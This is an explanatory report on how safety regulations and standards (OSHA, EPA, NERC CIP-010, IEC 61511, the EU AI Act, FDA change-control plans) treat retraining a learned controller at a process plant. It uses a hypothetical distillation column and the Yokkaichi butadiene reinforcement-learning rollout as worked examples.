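Even if retraining counts as a change, the rule prescribes no tests for it. According to the appendix, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough where the impact is "minor and well understood". For a complex or significant design change, the appendix suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. It doesn't mention running the new equipment alongside the old, or comparing the two on past upsets, for either kind of change.

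For most modifications, an experienced engineer can choose between the checklist and the hazard evaluation by looking at the drawing. No drawing shows where version B differs from version A, so the engineers have to compare the two versions before they can call the impact minor. In practice, they have to do some testing before they fill in the form, and they would then use the results for the entry on safety and health.

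The rule also leaves out much of what an owner cares about, because it exists to prevent catastrophic releases. A version B that wasted steam for a year without endangering anyone could pass a proper review.

### Waterworks and power stations

EPA's rule on accidental releases contains almost the same management-of-change duty as OSHA's standard (see the text in J. J. Keller's *Management of change*, 2024), but the rule does not apply equally to every plant. EPA explained in the Federal Register (1996) that processes already under OSHA's standard, and those in industries with a history of accidental releases, would have a prevention programme identical to the parallel parts of OSHA's. Other processes would have a streamlined programme, or minimal duties if an accident could not affect the public. The streamlined programme requires a new hazard review after a major change in the process but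 has no general management-of-change procedure.

Many public waterworks fall into the streamlined group. Federal OSHA does not regulate state and municipal employers, although states that run their own OSHA programmes do. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that water and wastewater plants outside OSHA's rule are not in Program 3, EPA's strictest tier. Private plants with similar quantities of chlorine or sulphur dioxide are almost always in Program 3. The same learned controller for chlorine dosing could therefore need a formal change review at a private chemical works but not at a city waterworks.

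Much of what a learned controller does at a waterworks falls outside both rules. EPA's *Supplemental Risk Management Program Guidance for Wastewater Treatment Plants* covers chlorine, ammonia, sulphur dioxide and digester gas, and treats other regulated substances in the waste as too dilute to matter. A controller that only adjusts the blowers of an aeration basin handles none of these. RLTune also controls chemical dosing, and the rules could apply to that task but not to its others.

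OSHA's rule leaves out much of a gas-fired power station because it exempts hydrocarbon fuel that a site uses only for its own consumption, unless the fuel is part of a process with another highly hazardous chemical. The closest equivalent for the power grid is CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires owners of the more important control systems to record a baseline configuration, which includes the operating system, installed software (including custom software), open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document any change from that baseline. A utility that recorded its trained model as custom software would therefore have to authorise version B as a change.

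The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, will weaken that argument. It drops the baseline and requires authorisation only for changes that alter the behaviour of certain cybersecurity controls, "as defined by the Responsible Entity". It lists software updates as an example of changes that may do so. New weights that use the same ports, accounts and patches would probably alter none of these controls, and the utility makes that judgement itself. If a vendor supplies the weights and the utility treats them as software, the utility must still verify their source and integrity where the vendor provides a way to do so.

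FERC approved the new version on 19 March in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It is meant to accommodate virtual machines, which are not tied to one server with one fixed configuration. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. Utilities may adopt it earlier, at 6, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order takes effect.

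For the most critical systems, CIP-010-5 requires a test before a change reaches production, and the utility must document how the test environment differs from the real one. The test covers only cybersecurity controls, so an updated controller that satisfied them but ran a boiler badly would pass. NERC also accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, a provision that could be useful elsewhere. OSHA's rule has no such provision, and a plant whose controller keeps learning cannot convene a review for every new set of weights. Approving the learning procedure and its limits once would be a practical answer, though OSHA's text does not address it.

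### Why the safety-system standards stop below the controller

Stricter rules govern changes to the layer beneath the learned controller. This layer is the safety instrumented system, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. The international standard for these systems in process plants is IEC 61511. Its parent standard is IEC 61508, whose Part 3 covers software. Under clause 17 of IEC 61511, a plant must analyse how a proposed modification would affect safety before carrying it out. If the modification could reduce safety, the engineers go back to the first design stage it affects and repeat the work from there. The records must include tests of the modification and tests showing that it did not impair the unchanged parts.

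IEC 61508-3 applies the same approach to software. Its recommended techniques include impact analysis, re-verification of the changed module and any modules it affects, and, at the higher safety levels, revalidation of the complete system. The US edition of IEC 61511 also has an exemption, since it requires procedures for approving changes "other than replacement" in kind, as the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* notes.

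If these clauses did apply to version B, engineers would have to treat the whole network as the changed module and re-verify its behaviour in every situation. The clauses save work by separating the modules that a change affects from those it does not, but a network uses the same weights across situations, so retraining can change its behaviour in any of them.

The safety standards usually do not apply to a learned controller, because they cover the functions that a plant relies on to reduce a specific risk to an agreed level. On the column, that function is the high-pressure interlock. The plant's safety case assumes that the interlock works even when the controller sets the steam flow far too high, so the controller needs no safety rating. It would need one if the hazard analysis counted it as a safeguard.

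A retrained controller can still affect the risk without touching the interlock. The expected rate of accidents is roughly

$$f = d \times p$$

where $d$ is how often the process calls on the interlock and $p$ is the probability that the interlock fails when called. If $p$ is 0.01 and version A lets the pressure reach the trip point once a year, the interlock fails to stop a pressure excursion about once a century. Version B might run the column closer to the limit to make more product and trip it four times a year. The same interlock would then fail about once in 25 years. Nobody has modified the safety system, but the assumption behind its design no longer holds. This is a good reason to compare how often the two versions approach each trip point, and to include the result in the management-of-change review.

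### The precedent of model predictive control

Refineries have dealt with a similar problem for decades with model predictive controllers. These controllers use a model of the process to predict the effect of their moves over the next minutes or hours, then choose the moves that best meet their targets within limits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* dates them to the early 1980s and counts more than 5,000 applications. When the plant's behavior drifts, engineers have to fit the model again using data from new tests.

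When a controller performs poorly, engineers first have to find out whether the model is the cause. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* lists model error among the possible causes, along with faulty analysers, poorly performing lower-level control loops, unusual disturbances and poor tuning. According to Control Global, engineers at the refiner Tesoro planned to track model quality over time to judge when the plant needed new tests. The same diagnosis would be worthwhile before anyone retrains version A, since version B would learn the fault if it were trained on eight weeks of logs from a faulty analyser.

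Next, engineers run a pretest to check for problems with instruments, loops and tuning. They then run a step test, moving each input and recording how the process responds. In *How to setup and identify process models for MPC*, Mark Darby recommends moving the process the way the finished controller will. For example, if the controller will adjust flow setpoints, the test should too. Engineers can also run the test with the controller active. A patent, *Apparatus and method for model quality estimation and model adaptation*, describes a tester that keeps the process within its operating limits, updates the model, and repeats the cycle until every part of the model reaches a set quality level.

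Before putting the new model into service, engineers commonly simulate the controller with it and compare the model's predictions with live data. For controllers that update their models continuously, MathWorks' *Plant Model Update Strategy for Adaptive MPC* advises tuning the controller for normal conditions first and testing in simulation how much prediction error it can tolerate.

These accounts describe the engineering in some detail and show that engineers do more than load the new model. None covers how a plant classifies that model under management of change, so they are not evidence that engineers treat the update as a formal change.

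The case for approving version B with a checklist is weak, even if many plants approve re-identified models that way. A linear predictive controller for the column, with two inputs and three controlled variables, would have six response curves. An engineer can plot the old and new curves together and see that steam now warms the column by 30% more, as it should with a clean reboiler. The targets and limits are separate from the model and stay the same. If version B had two hidden layers of 64 units each, it would have 6,274 weights and biases, with the model, the targets and the trade-offs all mixed together in them. The update to the linear model fits the appendix's phrase "well understood" far better than version B does.

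Some learned controllers are closer to the precedent than others. In the gas-separation study by Rebello and colleagues, the objective sat in a separate optimiser, so after an update engineers would only have to check the network's predictions. The network's response curves are harder to read than six straight gains, but this check would still be narrower than one for a whole new policy.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

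The joint guidance from CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK covers learned models directly. Its advice to test outside production first makes sense for an update too. The section on monitoring also advises owners to validate and refine models continuously in simulated environments before deployment, and to keep updating them with new plant data. It recommends establishing a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup.

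The agencies distinguish between passive systems, which give recommendations, and active ones, which influence control directly. Owners can feed a passive system's recommendations into their existing change-management process. For active systems, the agencies urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that bring a person in. These safeguards cover the controller's behavior while it is running. The agencies link change management only to a passive system's outputs and do not extend it to installing a new model.

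Their advice on failure is more specific. AI-enabled processes should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for doing so when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Safety and incident response plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI system. On the column, the steam and reflux setpoints could return to fixed values whenever purity stays too low for half an hour under version B. Such a fallback limits the damage from a bad update, provided the fault shows up in the plant's measurements.

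The agencies note that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business IT rather than industrial control. They do not say how much testing an update needs, or whether a model fine-tuned on last month's data needs less than one with a new architecture. They also do not define what it means to validate an updated model. One owner might spend three months testing version B on dedicated test equipment, on realistic hardware and in a limited live trial, while another might rerun a set of simulated upsets over a weekend, and both could reasonably say they had followed the advice.

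## Do rules written for learned models require retesting after retraining?

Several rules written for trained models are more specific than the CISA guidance about what an update requires. Most of them protect patients or people who depend on public utilities, so few process plants have to follow them. A plant can still adopt their approach to changes in an approved model.

| Text | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
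|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Mainly providers, i.e. whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name | Law, but the duties reach utilities only from 2 December 2027 |
| Annex 22 to the EU guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP) | Medicines manufacturers | Draft |
| US predetermined change control plans | Makers of medical devices that choose to submit one | In force |
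| US rules on changes to approved drugs, which cover near-infrared models | Drug manufacturers | In force |
| Trustworthiness levels T0 to T5 for embodied AI | Nobody | Research proposal from July 2026 |

### Which plant controllers the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical works and refineries are not on the list, so Annex III does not cover the controller on the invented column. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a pressure vessel, that an outside body must assess. On the column, the interlock is the safety component rather than the controller.

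The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

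Utilities mostly buy learned controllers to save energy or chemicals, so that last exception will often decide the matter. Chlorine dosing at a waterworks is a hard case. A bad update that halved the dose could let pathogens through, but if an independent analyser shut off the supply in time, the update would interrupt service without making anyone ill from the water. The regulation does not specify whether to judge the controller's failure with the other safeguards working or without them.

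The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, released for consultation in May 2026, seem to take other safeguards into account. The examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page exclude a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. They also exclude a system that forecasts demand on a power grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. By that reasoning, a learned controller above a sound base layer would usually be excluded too.

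None of the examples for water, gas, heating or electricity is a controller that writes setpoints to the process. The closest example is from road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that only analyses traffic flow is not. The examples are also inconsistent about systems that an operator could do without. A system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges counts as a safety component partly because it is an extra, like an emergency button, while the traffic analyser is excluded partly because traffic systems can function without it. Operators can usually run a plant without its learned controller, so these examples would support either classification.

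Keeping the controller in advisory mode would not settle the question either. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Another firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), adds that the operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, a condition that will matter more in practice. The same trained controller could therefore be high-risk at a big city's waterworks but not at a small town's, and the operator need not tell the vendor about its designation. All of this could still change, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

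### When retraining is a substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against requirements such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a new assessment is required even if the current user keeps using the modified system, so in-house retraining is not exempt.

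Suppose a controller like version A doses chlorine at a large waterworks and counts as high-risk. Retraining it the same way on newer data would not change its purpose. Whether retraining affects compliance depends on how one reads "affects". The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Retraining almost always changes accuracy a little, so nearly every update would count if the phrase is read literally. A more lenient reading would count an update only if the new version no longer reached the accuracy that the provider declared.

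Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, treats routine retraining as an unsettled case. In one example, an employer regularly retrains a recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift between demographic groups. Similarly, a dosing controller could keep its average accuracy but get worse on cold, turbid water.

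Schnurr would normally leave routine updates outside the rule, because developers might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid another assessment. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and they have an interest in a lenient reading. Schnurr's concern is still reasonable for a plant, since a controller that nobody dares to retrain keeps drifting. Schnurr also acknowledges that many small updates can add up to a large one, and suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification.

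Updating one model can cause problems in another system that nobody updated. Schnurr describes a hospital where one model scores patients' risk before surgery and two others use the score, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and one to set alarm thresholds. A planned recalibration improves the first model, but the other two then receive scores outside the range on which their developers validated them. A plant with learned controllers on successive units has the same problem. If version B holds the column's product slightly wetter or drier, the next unit receives a feed that its controller was not trained on.

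#### Changes determined in advance

A provider can avoid reassessment by planning the change. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception is meant for learning like RLTune's continual adjustment.

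The exception is a weaker fit for a frozen controller that engineers retrain every few months, because the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But such a controller hardly needs the exception. The definition in Article 3(23) covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan, so it already excludes a retraining described in the first assessment. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about the hospital's first model, whose update followed a change plan declared in advance.

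This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. "Periodic retraining on plant data" would cover almost anything, including retraining on a dataset that contains no upsets. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice. No outside body checks that choice at the time for a utility's controller, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for critical infrastructure, which means the provider assesses its own system. A national authority may look at the file later.

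A new assessment may also require less than a full retest. The Act takes its concept of substantial modification from EU product law, and the Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. Like the similar clauses in the safety-system standards, this exemption saves little work when the change is a retrained network.

The Act requires metrics and thresholds set in advance, which amounts to a pass/fail test, but does not specify what they should be. Official standards could define them, but only one standard, on quality management, has been published, and the rest are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr described them as still forthcoming in June 2026, and the drafts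 issued in May cover only which systems are high-risk.

#### Existing controllers and live trials

The Omnibus applies the Act to controllers already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their designs change significantly from that date on. A recital in the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the first retraining that qualifies as one would bring an older controller under the full set of duties at once. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities, which may include municipal waterworks, have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the designs change.

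If a waterworks' own engineers substantially modify a vendor's high-risk controller, the waterworks becomes the controller's provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A utility that wants to retrain in-house could use that list when negotiating the purchase contract.

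The retest itself can raise a legal question. The Act exempts research and testing before a system enters service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems tested in those conditions need a testing plan, registration and oversight by the authorities. Schnurr points out that running an updated version inside a live service could count as either development or deployment. A limited closed-loop trial at a waterworks would raise the same doubt. Shadow mode is less risky for the public because no action reaches the plant, but it uses live data outside a laboratory, and the Act has no separate category for it.

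### Draft Annex 22 and medicines manufacture

The draft Annex 22 is stricter about retesting than the AI Act. It covers models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The annex could apply to the column's controller if the column recovered solvent for a drug ingredient and the solvent's purity affected the drug.

Under the draft, manufacturers may use only static models in such applications. This excludes any model that keeps learning while it runs, with no exception like the AI Act's for learning that the provider planned in advance. Version A and version B would be admissible because each has fixed weights, but RLTune would not be.

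Clause 10.1 puts the tested model under change control. The manufacturer must evaluate any change to the model, the system around it or the process in which it is used, and decide whether the model needs a retest. A decision not to retest must be "fully justified" by the engineer who wants to skip the test, which OSHA's exemption for a replacement in kind does not require.

Clause 10.1 also covers the reboiler replacement on the column, which OSHA's rule would usually exempt. The new reboiler is a change to the process, so the manufacturer would have to consider retesting version A before relying on it again.

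The draft lets the manufacturer decide how large the retest should be, but it requires test data that are independent of the training data and acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The second requirement was probably written for a model that replaces a human inspector. Applied to an update, it would make the old version's measured performance the minimum for the new one, which a plant can enforce only if it has measured the old version properly.

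None of this is binding yet, and the exclusion of adaptive models may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that respondents to the 2025 consultation supported accommodating technologies such as generative AI, and that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing its position. The agency called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss guardrails and other controls, with a public first day and a closed session of the drafting group on the second. It expected a report of the experts' recommendations to follow. The debate is mostly about language models, so a relaxed rule might allow them but still exclude self-adjusting process controllers.

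### US change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving updates before they are made. A medical device maker normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission for each one. A plan for an AI-enabled device should have three parts, according to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024.

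The first part describes the modifications specifically enough for the maker to test each one. "Retrain to improve performance" would be too vague, but retraining an image classifier to accept pictures from one more type of scanner could qualify. The second part, a modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect and separate the data, retrain the model, evaluate it against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update to users. An update that fails the evaluation is not installed on the device. The third part, an impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each modification, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

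For a change outside the plan, the maker must follow the ordinary procedure and decide whether the change needs a new submission. Changes under the plan must also keep the device's intended use, so a plan cannot allow a device that flags scans for a doctor to become one that diagnoses on its own.

On paper, the FDA's treatment of planned changes resembles the EU's. But FDA reviewers can refuse a description that is too broad or a protocol that is too weak, whereas the provider of a utility controller in the EU approves its own plan. A chemical plant that copies the FDA format without an independent reviewer loses much of the protection. A process-safety engineer from another site could review the plan.

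### Near-infrared models in drug manufacture

The FDA also regulates a kind of trained model already used in process plants. Drug manufacturers shine near-infrared light on a powder or tablet and use a calibrated statistical model to estimate its moisture or drug content from the reflected spectrum. A new supplier, a replacement lamp or a different particle size can shift the spectra, so these models need updates for as long as they are in use.

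The FDA's 2021 guidance on near-infrared procedures uses the same grades as for any change to an approved drug. The grade depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. For a major change, the manufacturer must wait for approval before distributing the product. For a moderate change, it files a supplement and can distribute the product at once or after 30 days, depending on the change. It reports a minor change in its next annual report.

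These grades depend on the possible consequences of a change, not on how many parameters it alters. Adding a few spectra to a model that helps operators watch a dryer has little potential for harm, but adding the same spectra to a model that decides whether tablets can leave the factory has much more. A plant could grade updates to a learned controller in the same way, by asking what would happen if the update were wrong and which layer would catch the error.

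Manufacturers must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before they distribute the product. A low grade spares them a wait, but they still have to do the testing. They can also submit a protocol in advance, with tests and acceptance criteria, and the FDA may then allow a lower grade for changes that follow it. This works much like the plan for medical devices, which came later.

### A graded scheme for embodied AI

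*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a research proposal from July 2026, tries to do something similar for robots, vehicles and other physical systems that sense, decide and move. It sets out six levels, from T0, with no substantiated trustworthiness, to T5, where trustworthiness is sustained under governed change. The scheme is explicitly non-normative and is not a basis for certification.

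Each level applies to one system in one configuration, with a stated task, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. On the column, a level that version A earned in advisory mode would not carry over to closed loop, even with the same weights, because the controller's authority has changed. The engineers also could not assume that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. The scheme reserves re-evaluation of the whole system for larger changes.

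Grading changes is sensible for hardware and ordinary software, where engineers can often see what a change will affect. It is harder with retraining, because an update that looks small in the change log may alter behaviour a lot, as it did for the Atari agents that Schaul and colleagues studied. According to the survey itself, components that each pass their own checks can also fail together when their assumptions conflict. A plant that wants to use grades would do better to measure how often the updated controller and the current one disagree on recorded data before grading the update.

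### A three-line change plan for the column

The FDA's three headings also suit the invented column. Before anyone trains version B, the plant could put the following plan through its management-of-change procedure:

1. Engineers may replace the network's weights by rerunning version A's training recipe on recent logs, with the same inputs, outputs, flow limits, network shape, penalties and training settings.
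2. In a simulator refitted to the current equipment, the candidate must keep the column safe through every archived upset and bring the pressure close to its trip point at most 10% more often than version A; it then runs for two weeks in shadow mode, where engineers must explain every large disagreement with the incumbent.
3. Retraining may spoil the response to rare upsets or push the column towards its interlock; the tests look for both, and the flow limits, the interlock and a return to the incumbent contain what they miss.

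Version B fits the first line because only its weights differ. Once it passes the tests in the second line, it can go into service without a new debate about whether retraining counts as a change. If it fails, the engineers cannot relax the 10% margin to let it through, because that would change the plan and require a new approval. The margin is also of little use unless they run enough simulations to measure it, as Cowling's ten-trial tests of a robot arm showed.

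Suppose customers complain about purity, and the engineers train a version C with double the penalty for impure product. Only that setting changes, and the data, inputs and network are the same as version B's. The plan still doesn't cover version C, because the third line covers a controller that learns the old trade-off badly, and version C is meant to learn a new one. It might maintain purity by boiling harder, which uses more steam and raises the pressure even on ordinary days. That change deserves its own impact assessment, even if version C would pass every test in the second line.

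Retraining often comes with a hyperparameter search. If the search picked a different learning rate, the first line would also put that update outside the plan, even though nobody wanted the column to behave differently. The engineers could widen the line to allow learning rates within a stated range, but they would have to do so before the search and explain why the tests are strong enough to cover the extra variation.

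The second line compares each candidate with version A, not with the version currently in control. If each candidate could approach the trip point 10% more often than its predecessor, five successive updates could raise the rate by 61% even though each complied with the plan. Using version A as a fixed reference prevents this build-up, which is the reason for Schnurr's periodic check. The reference has to be renewed when the plant itself changes, so the engineers would first rerun version A in the refitted simulator and then compare the candidate with that result.

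The plan's legal status would depend on the plant. At a US chemical works, it would be only an internal authorisation. For a high-risk controller at an EU waterworks, the provider could include the same three lines, adapted to chlorine, in the technical documentation at the first conformity assessment. Version B would then be a foreseen change, but version C would need a new conformity assessment if the new penalty affected compliance.

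## What does repeating the shadow, advisory and limited-control stages show?

The change plan for the column requires a simulator test and two weeks of shadow mode before version B takes over. A more cautious plan would repeat every stage that version A went through, including an advisory stage and a limited period in closed loop. These stages produce different evidence the second time, because a learned controller is already running the process and the operators no longer run it by hand.

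### A butadiene column in Yokkaichi

One of the best-documented first rollouts took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and distills it to separate it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. On one column, operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance, and attempts to automate the job with PID loops and predictive control had failed.

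In August 2020 the plant and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began a project to train a controller for these valves. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train the controller with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports about 30 learning trials. The engineers then ran the trained controller on past operating data to check its stability and its response to problems. On live data they checked stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions.

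Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of the later stages. The team went back to training whenever the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The controller then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. It ran this way for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-spec product.

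Over the following year the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems. Control Global produced its account with Yokogawa's support, and Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's user conference. The main events are probably accurate, but a minor problem could easily have gone unmentioned.

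### An update without a published retest

The plant shut down for maintenance after the 35 days, and the accounts differ on which version of the model ran the column afterwards. Yokogawa (2023), in a joint release with ENEOS Materials, lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, also write in *Smart control, real impact* that the model resumed operation without needing retraining. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after Yokogawa modified the model using information about how the controller had behaved in operation.

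All three statements can be true if the first version would have coped and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. None of them specifies whether the modification involved retraining or only a change such as new limits. ENEOS Materials' own report to a Japanese public-private council on plant safety, *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), says that AI control has run in the butadiene plant since January 2022 and that a second project has begun, but it does not mention retraining either. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether anyone has ever retrained this controller.

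It also leaves out how the team tested the April version. The first version controlled the valves until 21 February, and the new one was running by the end of April, with a shutdown in between. Those ten weeks or less were too short for a second six-month advisory stage, so Yokogawa and ENEOS seem to have shortened the rollout for the update, and by their account nothing went wrong. Most of the four-year record must therefore come from the April version or a later one, not the version that operators had reviewed for six months. This gives mild support for retesting an update less thoroughly than the original, but it is a single case reported by companies that sell or use the product.

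### Shadow mode with version A in control

When the Yokkaichi engineers first checked their controller against live data, they could compare it only with operators who moved two valves four times an hour. Version B's engineers have a much better basis for comparison, because version A computes a steam flow and a reflux flow every minute. Two weeks of shadow mode therefore yield 20,160 pairs of moves, one from each version, computed from the same readings.

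Engineers can measure the size of each disagreement as a percentage of the steam valve's range. The average size is nearly useless because it hides large but brief disagreements. Suppose both versions close the valve by 10% of its range after a sudden drop in feed, but version B does so three minutes later. They differ by ten points for those three minutes and agree for the rest of the day, so the daily average is 0.02 points. Engineers can learn more from the largest disagreements and a record of what the column was doing at the time.

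In that example, if the engineers shift version B's moves three minutes earlier and the two records then match, version B has learned the right response but makes it late, perhaps because it relies on a slower sensor.

The direction of the difference between the two versions' steam flow settings is useful because the engineers know what the update should change. With the clean reboiler, version B should mostly set a lower steam flow than version A for the same readings. If it steadily sets a higher one, that needs an explanation even if the difference is small. If the sign of the difference flips from minute to minute, version B may be switching between near-equal options, which would wear the valve.

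The limit of shadow mode is that version A's moves produce every reading, so version B's own effects on the column stay unseen. A small model shows how much this can hide. Let $y_t$ be the column temperature's deviation from target in °C, $u_t$ the change in steam as a percentage of its range, and $d_t$ a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+0.5\,u_t+d_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,y_t$$

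Version A has $k=1$ and halves every deviation within a minute, which keeps the temperature's standard deviation at about 0.12 °C. Suppose version B has $k=4.2$. In shadow mode it always moves in the same direction as version A at the same moment, and the two typically differ by only 0.37% of the steam range. An alarm set for disagreements above 1% would go off in fewer than one minute in a hundred. If version B were in control, however, it would multiply each deviation by $1-0.5\times4.2=-1.1$, so the column's temperature would swing between too hot and too cold, 10% further each minute.

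In the shadow data, version B's moves are 4.2 times as large as version A's. Engineers would see this at once if they plotted one version's moves against the other's, and from that ratio and a decent estimate of the effect of steam they could work out that the loop would be unstable. If they looked only at the differences between the moves, they would probably approve version B.

A disagreement does not prove a fault. Version A learned on the fouled reboiler, so it may be the one that is wrong. Different behaviour can also work equally well, as with the running robots that Hussing and colleagues trained, which reached similar scores with quite different movements. An unfamiliar valve movement is also weak evidence of a fault. The staff at Yokkaichi say their controller sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of, and that they learn from watching it. Somebody has to work through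 the large disagreements one by one, which takes more effort than running the shadow test.

Extending shadow mode is a slow way to test the controller on rare events. If cooling water fails twice a year on average, a two-week test has about a 7% chance of including a failure. The test would have to last 18 months for a 95% chance, and the reboiler would be fouling again by then.

### Handing the valves back to the operators

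The first advisory stage added little work at ENEOS because the operators were already adjusting the two valves by hand. They continued to do so for six months, but now with recommendations they could accept or refuse. A second advisory stage would mean taking a working controller off the valves and returning them to manual operation. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators would make 96 rounds a day, or about 17,500 in six months. Some would not have done this for years, and newer operators would never have done it.

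The test would also be less realistic with an operator making the moves by hand. Staff at Yokkaichi say nobody can operate both valves at the same time, as the controller does. On the invented column, an operator who enters values every 15 minutes would apply only one in 15 of version B's moves. If purity fell, the engineers could not tell whether version B or the slower pace had caused it.

Extra steam use adds to the cost of repeating the stages. If a controller uses 40% less steam than manual control, it uses 60% of the manual amount, so losing the whole saving would raise consumption by two thirds. That is the worst case, because operators who follow good recommendations would keep part of the saving.

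Repeating the advisory stage lets a person judge each move before it takes effect. This check was valuable in the first rollout, when the operators knew the valves better than anyone and did not yet trust the controller. By the time of Yokogawa's undated account, the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. Operators that confident will probably enter whatever version B recommends, and then the plant takes on the extra work of manual operation without getting an independent check. Sakura valued the six months partly because they taught operators to understand and trust the model, but operators who already trust a controller need to be a bit more suspicious when it is updated.

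Operators would have less work if version A stayed in control and they saw only its largest disagreements with version B, perhaps 20 a day, with the readings that led to them. They could judge version B's moves without running the column, enter by hand any they agreed with, and watch the result. Since version B has the same purpose as version A, this seems a better use of their time than months of entering moves. A full advisory stage makes more sense for version C, the retrained controller with double the penalty for impure product, because operators would have to learn why it boils harder and when that is right.

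### A live trial with narrow limits and a fixed end

Version B's moves affect the column continuously only once it has closed-loop authority. In a limited trial, it has that authority within a narrow range and for a fixed time.

Suppose the engineers let the unstable version B from the small model move the steam by at most 2% of its range in either direction. Small disturbances set off the oscillation, and within about 20 minutes the swings reach half a degree, about four times the normal deviation. They stop growing there because the limit caps every correction. After less than half an hour of these swings, the engineers have found a fault they could easily have missed in two weeks of shadow mode.

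The 35-day run at Yokkaichi was a time-limited trial with a criterion the plant had set beforehand. According to Chemical Processing, the column had to run entirely under the AI's control for at least 30 days before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Ending the trial at a shutdown is convenient because the column stops anyway, so the team can study the results before deciding what should run next.

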